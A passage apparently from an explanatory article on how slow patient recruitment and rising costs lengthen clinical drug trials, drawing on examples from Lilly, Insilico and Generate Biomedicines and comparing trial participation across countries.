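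Faster recruitment for clinical trials may save more time. Ricks said that about half of Lilly's seven years in the clinic is spent waiting for patients, after the company has written the plan and trained the hospitals. Halving that wait would save a year and three quarters, not much less than halving discovery would. This possible saving also makes Rau's target of five years look less unrealistic. If the ten years he starts from are the industry's average time in the clinic, Lilly already takes three years less, and it could reach five by cutting the wait from three and a half years to one and a half. If the ten years include discovery, Lilly is much less likely to reach five.

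The rentosertib trial shows how slowly trials enrol patients. Each patient is treated for a year, so to have results in October 2029, Insilico must enrol the last patient by about October 2028, 25 months after the first. The trial needs 320 patients from 47 hospitals, which means each hospital must find one roughly every four months. If the hospitals found patients twice as fast, the trial would end a year sooner. Generate Biomedicines expects to need more than two years to enrol patients in its two trials of GB-0895, each with 786 people.

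Lilly has tried several ways to recruit trial participants faster. It searches medical records for people with high levels of lipoprotein(a), a form of cholesterol that had no treatment, and invites them to join a trial. For a study on preventing Alzheimer's disease, it used a single investigator for the whole United States, with video appointments and blood tests before anyone had to travel for a brain scan. Ricks said Lilly screened more than 80,000 people this way and filled the study faster than any previous Alzheimer's trial.

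AI could help with such searches, for example by reading doctors' notes to find people who meet a trial's conditions. But much of the delay comes from how countries organise health care. According to Ricks, only 4% of American cancer patients take part in trials, compared with more than 25% in Spain and Australia. In Australia one ethical approval covers the whole country, while an American company has to get approval from each hospital system separately, a requirement that a new law might change but better AI would not.

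Trials are also becoming more expensive. Ricks said their cost had risen by 7 or 8% a year over the past decade, enough to double it in about ten years. At that rate, rising costs would soon cancel out even a 22% saving from better phase 2 results. Faster recruitment would also lower costs, because a company pays for hospitals and staff while it waits for patients to enroll.

Lilly's efforts to fill its Alzheimer's study could not shorten the treatment and follow-up that came after. By November 2025, all the participants had finished their nine months of treatment, and Lilly was waiting to see which of them would develop symptoms.
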